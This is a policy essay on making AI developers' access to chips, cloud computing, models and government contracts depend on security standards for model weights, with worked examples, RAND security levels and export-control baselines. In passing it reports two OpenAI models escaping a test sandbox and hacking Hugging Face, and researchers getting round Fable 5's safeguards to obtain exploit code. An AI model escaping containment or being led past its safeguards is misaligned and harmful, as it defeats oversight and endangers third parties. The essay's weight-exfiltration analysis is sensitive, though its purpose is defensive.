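# Making access to computing power and sensitive systems depend on security standards for AI developers

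## How access can enforce security where law cannot reach

Conditional access means supplying a resource only to those who meet stated requirements and keep meeting them. The practice is old. A company that wants to do classified work for the US government must first protect classified documents to the government's standard, and it loses the work if it stops. In artificial intelligence, the resource could be advanced chips, rented computing power, a powerful model, or government data and contracts, and a developer would have to guard its systems against theft and tampering to get it. This can bind a developer even in a country whose government demands no such protection, provided the developer wants the resource.

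### Who pays for a stolen model

A thief would most like to steal an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and ranks defending weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

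When a model's weights are stolen, the developer bears only part of the loss, and other people bear the rest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that thieves could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains the developer. The report also describes very uneven defences. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, so the concern still rests on what thieves could do.

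In April 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the others guessed the model's location from details that hackers had earlier taken from a different firm. The group reportedly gained use of the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights because Anthropic can close an account but cannot recall a copied file.

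In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment during one of the company's own tests, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a provider of open-source AI tools, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, which sells AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, the second time through an outside cloud provider. They took billing records, datasets and access credentials, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion, a software company, then had to tell some of its own customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks, that the breach had affected them.

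Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that externalities can lead rational firms to spend too little on cybersecurity. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, derived a limit on this shortfall. Counting the harm to outsiders raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the loss that outsiders can expect.

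Tarn, a hypothetical AI developer, works in a country with no AI security law. It has trained a model with one trillion parameters, or weights. Tarn stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, so the model takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To train and run it, Tarn rents 20,000 chips from a local data centre, all in the same class as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022.

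Suppose that Tarn, if it does nothing more about security, has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that the theft would cost Tarn $200 million and everybody else $2 billion. (Both sums are made up.) Tarn's expected loss is $20 million and the outsiders' is $200 million. In the original Gordon–Loeb model, a firm that considers only its own losses has a similar ceiling on security spending, 37% of its expected loss, which is $7.4 million here. The outsiders' losses could justify up to $74 million more. Tarn might therefore reasonably spend only $7 million when the best amount for everyone could be as high as $81 million.

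The 37% is a ceiling, so the true gap could be much smaller, and it depends on assumptions about how fast spending lowers the chance of a breach. It also limits how much security spending a rule-maker can reasonably demand, since harm to outsiders does not justify security at any price. The $2 billion is the least certain input, because any such figure is a guess without a confirmed theft of weights to base it on.

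### Where the law stops

The usual remedy for this kind of underspending is a legal duty. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act imposes security duties on developers of the most capable models available in the EU. Tarn may escape both laws if it offers nothing in Europe and has no staff or property in California. Officials in either place would have no premises to inspect and little to seize, even if their laws applied.

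They may still have leverage over Tarn. Its 20,000 chips probably came from an American designer, and it will want newer ones.

### Four roles and three tools

Using that hold to enforce security takes four roles. The *rule-setter* writes the security standard and decides the consequences of a breach. For Tarn, this could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The *supplier*, such as a chip maker or cloud company, controls the resource. The *recipient* wants the resource and has to meet the standard. The *administrator* grants access, checks the recipient's compliance and reports breaches to the rule-setter.

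One organisation can fill several of these roles. Tarn's local data centre is a recipient when it buys chips and a supplier when it rents them out. A government agency that shares its own data both supplies the resource and sets the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies providing computing power should secure the infrastructure, keep records of use, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut customers off. This would make the companies both suppliers and administrators. The paper presents these duties as a complement to rules for developers. The proposal has precedents in other industries. Governments require airlines to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and require banks to keep records and block illicit payments.

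The rule-setter and its partners have three tools. An *access condition* makes supply depend on meeting the security standard. Under an *audit right*, the recipient agrees in advance to let someone check its compliance. A *sanction* is the consequence of a breach, ranging from a warning to ending supply.

The audit right matters most when the developer is in another country. American law gives inspectors no authority to enter Tarn's offices, but Tarn can agree by contract to admit them whenever the administrator asks. Without that right, the rule-setter has to rely on Tarn's own account of its security. The rule-setter also needs a sanction, because otherwise Tarn can ignore a bad audit report.

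### What consent changes

A regulator has authority over a company that operates on its territory, whether or not the company agrees, and can enforce its orders through fines, courts and sometimes prison. Under conditional access, the recipient agrees to the terms because it wants something, and the worst it ordinarily faces is losing that thing. But a developer that needs 20,000 chips to stay in business would probably rather pay California's maximum fine several times over than go without them.

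Because developers must consent to the standard, there is also a limit to how much a rule-setter can demand. Tarn will accept a standard only if meeting it costs less than doing without the resource. Say that switching to another source of computing power would cost Tarn an extra $60 million a year. Tarn would then accept a standard that cost $40 million a year but reject one that cost $81 million, the top of the range in the earlier calculation, even if that were the right amount for the world as a whole. A developer that rejects the offer has no obligation to meet any of the standard, so the scheme may lose exactly the companies that value security least. A regulator with jurisdiction could require those companies to comply anyway. Heim and colleagues see a related danger in their own proposal, which is that AI work may move to places with laxer oversight unless many countries adopt it.

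At the other extreme, the recipient has no alternative, so its consent is mostly a formality. A nuclear plant operator in the United States technically applies for a licence and accepts its conditions, but nobody can run a reactor without one. Advanced chips fall somewhere between a reactor licence and an ordinary commercial contract, depending on how good the substitutes are.

A rule-setter can also place the condition on a country. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise a plan for an international body that would certify whether each jurisdiction's AI rules, and its enforcement of them, meet a common standard. Member states could commit to banning exports of specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions and refusing imports of goods that contain AI from those jurisdictions. The plan is modelled on international bodies for aviation,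 shipping and money laundering. It puts pressure on governments to pass the missing laws, which could in time do more than a contract with any one company. But Tarn's country has no AI security law, so under such a ban Tarn would get no chips however well it guarded its weights, whereas a condition on the developer itself would let Tarn qualify alone.

### Evidence from American security regimes

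The fullest comparison of schemes like these is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on case studies of US regimes that get private organisations to adopt security standards, a literature review, and interviews conducted between January and March 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The text refers to seven regimes but lists eight case studies. The later side-by-side comparison omits one of them, FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for use by federal agencies. All eight appear below.

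| Regime | What it protects | Rationale | What binds the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical sites | Prevent catastrophe | Law, until the authority for it expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Power plants | Prevent catastrophe | A licence to operate |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electric grid | Fix weak links | Law, after years as a voluntary scheme |
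| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard | Card data | Fix weak links | Rules of an industry body |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Patient records | Protect sensitive data | Law |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | Protect sensitive data | Condition of classified work |
| Defence acquisition clause 252.204-7012 | Defence information on contractors' systems | Protect sensitive data | Term of the contract |
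| FedRAMP | Federal agencies' cloud services | Protect sensitive data | Condition of federal cloud business |

The rationales in the third column are RAND's. In an interdependent sector such as the grid, one careless utility can bring down its neighbours, so every member has an interest in a common minimum standard. The worst consequences of a security failure at a chemical plant or a reactor fall on the public, which is the externality problem again. A government that shares secrets with contractors wants them protected as well as it protects them itself, a rationale that doesn't depend on market failure. Mitch and colleagues think that versions of all three could justify a regime for AI. For Tarn, which holds no government data, the main justification is the danger to the public.

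They also divide the regimes by how they change a firm's incentives. Opt-in regimes increase the reward for compliance, usually with eligibility for government work. Mandatory regimes punish neglect through penalties or bad publicity. Conditional access is an opt-in regime, and RAND's assessment of that group is lukewarm. One of its options for AI would authorise developers to serve federal agencies if they met a security standard. Mitch and colleagues rate this option medium for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, while they rate standards fixed by law high on both. Their reason is that firms can stay away if they find the terms too strict, which also limits what Tarn will accept.

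Mitch and colleagues find that any kind of regime needs four elements. The first is institutional capacity, meaning a body with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The second is a set of security requirements, which may prescribe exact measures or only the result. The third is verification, because organisations that vouch for their own compliance often fall short. The fourth is enforcement, which can mean penalties, lost privileges or public exposure. Compliance was less consistent where one of the four was weak.

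For years, the electric grid industry's own reliability body ran voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. The body lobbied for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise violators. Until then, it could not compel companies to comply and, according to RAND, had no benefit to withdraw if they didn't. A voluntary scheme can have more leverage if it controls something companies want. FedRAMP, for example, can suspend a cloud company's authorisation, which shuts it out of federal business.

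It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI. Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach produces the best security, because there was too little public data on how secure the covered organisations were. Their four elements therefore explain compliance better than they explain why attackers fail. The interviews included relatively few current employees of AI labs, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. The regimes also apply mainly to organisations operating in the United States. If an American agency catches one of these organisations breaking the rules, it can usually fall back on American courts, which it could not do with Tarn.

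## Choosing what to withhold

The choice of resource largely decides how strict a security standard can be. The main candidates are chips, rented computing power, advanced AI models, and government contracts, data or land. Five tests help to compare them:

1. Need: how much the recipient would lose without the resource.
2. Substitutes: how easily it could get something similar elsewhere, including from China.
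3. Withdrawal: whether the supplier can end access after granting it.
4. Reach: how many of the developers with weights worth stealing want the resource.
5. Cost: what the supplier gives up when it refuses a customer.

How much a recipient needs the resource and whether it has substitutes determine the most it will pay to comply, which was $60 million a year in Tarn's case. If the supplier cannot withdraw the resource, the pressure to comply fades after delivery. The cost to the supplier also matters, because a supplier that loses a lot with every refusal will hesitate to refuse and will readily lobby against the rules.

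| Resource | Need | Substitutes | Withdrawal | Reach | Cost to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High | Few: Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's | Impossible after delivery, but the supplier can stop future shipments | Nearly all large developers, plus many other firms | High for a whole country, tiny for one buyer |
| Rented computing power | High for developers without their own chips | Other clouds, or buying chips | Possible within hours | Wide: OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs | Lost rent until another customer takes the capacity |
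| Advanced AI models | Low for a developer with its own model | Many, including Chinese open-weight models | Possible within hours | Mostly users of AI, fewer developers | Lost sales and lost trust |
| Government contracts, data or land | Low for a developer with mostly private customers | Private customers, data and sites | Possible for contracts, but not for copied data | Mostly domestic firms | The agency loses a vendor |

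### Chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the chips Nvidia produces in 2026 will have the same computing power on paper as 23 million of its H100 chips. It estimates that the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100. The company is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

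To replace its 20,000 H100-class chips, Tarn would need about 40,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei sells one version, the 950DT, for training large models, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that it will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Tarn would need an eighth of that output and would have to compete for it with China's own AI companies. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported that, in October, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company could not meet demand even within China and was supplying only a limited number of customers abroad. Huawei's sales abroad have begun to expand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) listed Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring, and *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026) reported that the company was selling the Ascend 950 in South Korea by late November.

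How much more Tarn would pay is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work. A developer's real switching cost could therefore be well above or below Tarn's $60 million.

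Chips are hard to use as leverage after delivery because nobody can recall them. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in, but Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the company cannot use it to disable a chip. Once Tarn has its chips, the supplier can put pressure on it only by withholding the next order.

A security condition on chip sales would reach nearly every large AI developer, provided it bound all the American chip designers at once. If only Nvidia imposed it, buyers could turn to AMD. But according to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so a condition on every chip would also burden many buyers who have no valuable model weights to protect.

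Refusing to sell to a whole country is expensive for the supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that China once provided up to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. But refusing to sell to Tarn would cost Nvidia very little, since 20,000 H100-equivalents are less than 0.1% of its estimated output for 2026.

### Rented computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held about a quarter. All five companies except Meta are major cloud providers. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

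Cloud companies already meter customers' use for billing, and Tang and Tran note that the companies can in principle cut it off in real time. Regulators may allow much more time. In November 2026, BIS extended its licensing rules to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Existing data centres had 90 days to get a licence, according to *New AI Export Controls* (2026) by the law firm Dechert. A sudden cut-off also harms people other than the customer. Dechert warns lenders that licensing limits can reduce a data centre's revenue and ability to repay its debts.

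Substitutes are easier to find for cloud access than for chips, because a customer can change clouds or buy its own hardware. Tang and Tran expect firms to buy chips, perhaps through smugglers, if cloud access tightens while some chips remain available, and to rent less if chips become easier to buy. A rule-setter that puts conditions on only one of the two may therefore push customers to the other.

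American cloud companies have no direct leverage over Tarn, which rents computing power from a data centre in its own country. That data centre could cut Tarn off within hours, but it would need a reason.

### Advanced AI models and the Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a supplier can withdraw a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

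Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give foreign nationals access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

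Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. He cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It is doubtful that either covers using a model. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules, and notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside them.

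The essay expects the government to respond by pointing to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers so that it gains some of that model's abilities. It considers this argument weak because the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the same restriction, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favourable to the government and called the legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

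The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick said officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. In the government's defence, Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

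Critics doubted that Fable 5 posed any special danger. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of outside security practitioners also called the directive misguided. If they were right, the directive withheld very little from foreign spies, who could have used Kimi instead.

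The process drew as much criticism. In a 2026 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would get the controls lifted, and who would decide. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Rasser blamed the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and of any remedy short of a shutdown. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

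The directive was a poor example of conditional access, since a customer in Canada could do nothing to qualify. It put pressure on Anthropic instead, which trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and promised government testers more early access to its models. A supplier that wants to cut off only some customers also has to know who its customers are beforehand. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on citizenship.

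BIS formally removed the standing American export control on model weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A security condition on model access would therefore need another letter like Lutnick's, a new rule, or terms in the developer's own contracts. Such a condition would have little effect on Tarn, which has its own model and could replace an American coding assistant with a Chinese one.

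### Government contracts, data and land

A government can end a contract or close a developer's database account, but it cannot retrieve data that the developer has already copied. It has the most leverage over land before anyone builds there, because evicting a working data centre would be slow and costly. Government contracts, data and land all attract mainly domestic firms.

Tarn has no US government business to lose, and even a domestic developer can do without government favour if it has enough private customers. Earlier in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its models. Anthropic still released Fable 5 to the public, which by its own count meant hundreds of millions of people.

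### Will buyers go elsewhere?

Buyers who dislike the conditions can leave, and each one that does gives a rival supplier more money to improve its product. In August 2025 the Chinese chip maker Cambricon reported a 4,300% rise in revenue, while Nvidia reported no sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for that market (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). A rise that steep usually starts from a very small base. Nvidia warned the US government, in a report that The Wire China has seen, that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

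Nvidia has not won back the Chinese market. Xu said in October 2026 that Huawei's chips were outselling Nvidia's there. The research firm IDC still puts Nvidia ahead, with 34% of the market to Huawei's 28%, according to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. Tom's Hardware, however, reported that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. Alibaba says it is training its next models on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*.

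This is good evidence that China will replace American chips where it can, but weaker evidence about how a company like Tarn would react to a security standard. Much of the shift followed outright bans, which companies could not lift by improving their security. When the US government allowed H200 sales on conditions, the Chinese government held its own companies back, reportedly by tying some imports to purchases of Chinese chips. H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter. Some Chinese companies might have accepted the American terms if their government had let them.

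The best reply to the objection is that the alternative suppliers cannot make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not catch up and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's forecast supports the first claim. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers could provide it in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's technology chief for Europe told Lupa.cz that the company has no current plans to sell AI chips there, because it wants to serve China first. Buyers who leave American suppliers might also still face conditions, since China is introducing export permits for its own AI technology, including language models.

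Chips will probably give whoever sets the rules leverage for the rest of this decade, though less each year. Tang and Tran warn that the conditions placed on access could shorten that period, because every extra layer of monitoring gives other countries a reason to build their own supply.

For models, the objection is much harder to answer. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme is building on it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Qwen is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model without Alibaba's permission. RUSI thinks the most capable closed models still have an edge in the hardest hacking tasks, but most customers do not need that.

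The Fable 5 directive gave rivals a selling point. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models, as Lawfare reported in July. These sales pitches do not show how many customers switched, but they point to a problem that strict standards alone would not create. Customers have less reason to comply if they could meet every requirement and still lose access within 90 minutes.

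### A lever for Tarn

For Tarn, the rule-setter should withhold chips and use the local data centre to cut off access. BIS could license new chips for the data centre only if it agrees to rent them only to developers that meet the security baseline, and to suspend any that stop meeting it. Chips are the resource Tarn would find hardest to replace, and the data centre can end rented access to them in hours. The experts Tang and Tran consulted thought attaching such conditions to exports for overseas data centres was "quite doable".

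If the data centre suspended Tarn, it would lose Tarn's rent but keep its own supply of chips, which it needs to serve its other customers. The arrangement depends on the data centre wanting more chips than it has. If it decides that the 20,000 it already rents to Tarn are enough, BIS has nothing to withhold. BIS should therefore set the condition before the next order, and delivering the chips in instalments would make its leverage last longer.

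## Writing the security standard

A security standard has to start with a decision about which attackers it should stop. Measures that keep out an amateur do little against an intelligence agency, and the stronger measures that might stop an agency could cost a developer more than access to the chips is worth. Much of the recent work on protecting model weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

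| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers only, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
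| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

An independent layer should hold even if every other layer fails. State agencies may know of many flaws in software that its makers have not found, so a defender has to assume that some layers will fail.

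Even SL2 requires more than some developers have done. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although the practice was declining.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate a company's defences and warns that they are not a complete standard. To use them, a rule-setter has to turn them into requirements that an inspector can check.

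### Work on the levels since 2024

The most detailed attempt to write a security standard for AI developers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the top security level. It describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the model weights in enclaves, sealed parts of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and any larger transfer has to travel on an encrypted physical device. The draft acknowledges that this might be unworkable for a developer that trains one model across several sites.

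The draft also leaves other problems open. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for some protections, and that chip makers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. Tarn could not fix either chip weakness, so a rule-setter that wants better-protected chips has to press the chip designers.

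The group behind the draft wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. On current trends, that may be late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that AI will be automating AI research before developers reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to speed up the work.

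A narrower version may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site that only runs finished models and concludes that proven technology is good enough to build one today. The site would have fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who could enter. Such a site might suit a defence ministry, but Tarn changes its software constantly and sells to the public.

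Other researchers have extended the scale beyond the theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five similar levels for protecting a model's underlying methods, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies SL4 and SL5 to tampering, such as planting a hidden behaviour in a model.

Governments have been slower to write standards. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* was still urging the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary security standards for the leading AI developers. NIST has issued a first public draft of a guideline on AI data centres, which covers the buildings and computing systems. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025, but it addresses AI systems in general. Rule-setters therefore have no official standard for frontier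 developers that they can copy.

### The baseline BIS attached to chips

BIS wrote its own security baseline in January 2025, in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the US export regulations. The baseline set the minimum security measures for validated end users, which are companies that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS has since rescinded the supplement, but it remains the most detailed baseline yet attached to chip access. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 contain most of the security rules.

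Paragraph 14 starts from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or controls, that the US government uses for its own systems. Many of the controls leave details for each organisation to decide. One, for example, requires an organisation to check whether staff are following the rules on installing software, but lets it choose how often. FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, specifies many of these details. Its *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets the frequency of this check as "continuously". FedRAMP High is the programme's strictest set of controls, for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm.

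BIS required data centres to meet the FedRAMP High requirements and named nine further controls:

| Control | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access rights based on a person's role | Staff reaching systems they do not need |
| AT-2(1) | Practical exercises in security training | Staff falling for fake emails and similar tricks |
| CA-8(3) | Test break-ins at the building | Weak doors, locks and guarding |
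| CM-7(4) | A list of banned programs | Software already known to be dangerous |
| CM-11(2) | Special permission to install software | Malicious software arriving through an ordinary account |
| IR-4(14) | A security operations centre | Attacks that go unnoticed |
| PE-3(3) | Guards at entrances day and night | Intruders |
| PM-3 | Money for security in the budget | Good plans that nobody pays for |
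| PS-7 | Security rules for contractors' staff | Outsiders with inside access |

Of the nine, the list of banned programs adds little, because FedRAMP already relies on a list of approved programs and blocks everything else. The rules for contractors matter more, as the reported leak of Mythos through a contractor's employee suggests.

Ordinary standards also do not define model weights, or the copies saved during training, as critical data, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out. BIS closed part of this gap by putting weights in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The foundation also notes that security tools have nowhere to inspect traffic on the fast networks linking AI chips, a problem BIS did not solve.

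Paragraph 14 also covered the hardware and the building. Companies needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, since an attacker who alters a machine may bypass its other defences. They also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Server rooms could not have windows, which makes it harder to break in or watch from outside. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system, with a response time of 15 minutes.

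At one gigabyte per second, an intruder with a portable drive could copy most of Tarn's one terabyte of weights in 15 minutes. Copying all of it would take just under 17 minutes, and a version compressed to half the size would take about eight. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues follows the rules for American intelligence facilities, which allow 15 minutes when secret material is locked in approved containers and five when it is not.

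Paragraph 15 dealt with AI systems in particular. Companies had to keep records of how people used their models, so that they could trace misuse. They also had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on devices that no other organisation used, because an attacker could otherwise rent space on the same machine and try to reach the weights from there. The rules did not apply to weights that a developer published on purpose.

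Paragraph 18 set rules for staff. Anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort had to pass a check against US sanctions lists. The company had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or of any country under a US arms embargo, such as China. People who had worked for private companies based in any of these places needed extra vetting.

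Checking where employees used to work would miss many spies. RAND explains that a foreign agency can recruit an employee while hiding its identity, for example by posing as a campaigner for openness or a company offering paid work. BIS partly covered this risk by also requiring a programme to detect insider threats.

### How fast the weights could leave

The most original rule in paragraph 15 limited how fast data could leave. Tarn's weights are a very large file, while its model's answers are short pieces of text, so a connection can be fast enough to deliver the answers but too slow for a thief who controls it to steal the weights quickly.

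BIS told companies to examine every interface through which anyone could reach the weights, even indirectly. They had to work out how fast each interface needed to send data to do its job, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If someone could copy out the weights at that rate in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow API (application programming interface), which accepts a fixed set of requests, such as "answer this prompt". The company had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

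Tarn's threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which is one terabyte (1,000,000,000,000 bytes) divided by six months (about 15,768,000 seconds). An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second is almost 2,000 times faster and could transfer the whole model in a little over two hours.

A thief would probably compress the weights first. Tarn stores each weight in 8 bits, but models often still work well at 4 bits, so RAND advises defenders to assume the thief will take a 4-bit copy. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND therefore suggests planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less.

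| What the thief needs to take | Size | Rate that moves it in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's weights as stored, at 8 bits each | 1,000 GB | 63 kB per second |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 32 kB per second |
| A tenth of the stored size | 100 GB | 6.3 kB per second |
| A tenth of the 4-bit size | 50 GB | 3.2 kB per second |

BIS did not specify which size to use. If Tarn's model writes 50 tokens, or word fragments, per second for each user, and each token takes up four bytes, then each user receives 200 bytes per second. Tarn could serve about 317 people at once before reaching 63 kilobytes per second, but only about 32 before reaching 6.3. Any successful public service would exceed both limits, so Tarn would have to run it through a narrow API whichever size it used. The choice matters more for internal tools, which engineers like to keep flexible.

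The rule also had a loophole because it applied to each interface separately. If Tarn had ten interfaces, each running at 60 kilobytes per second, all of them would be under the limit, but a thief who controlled all ten could take the full terabyte in 19 days.

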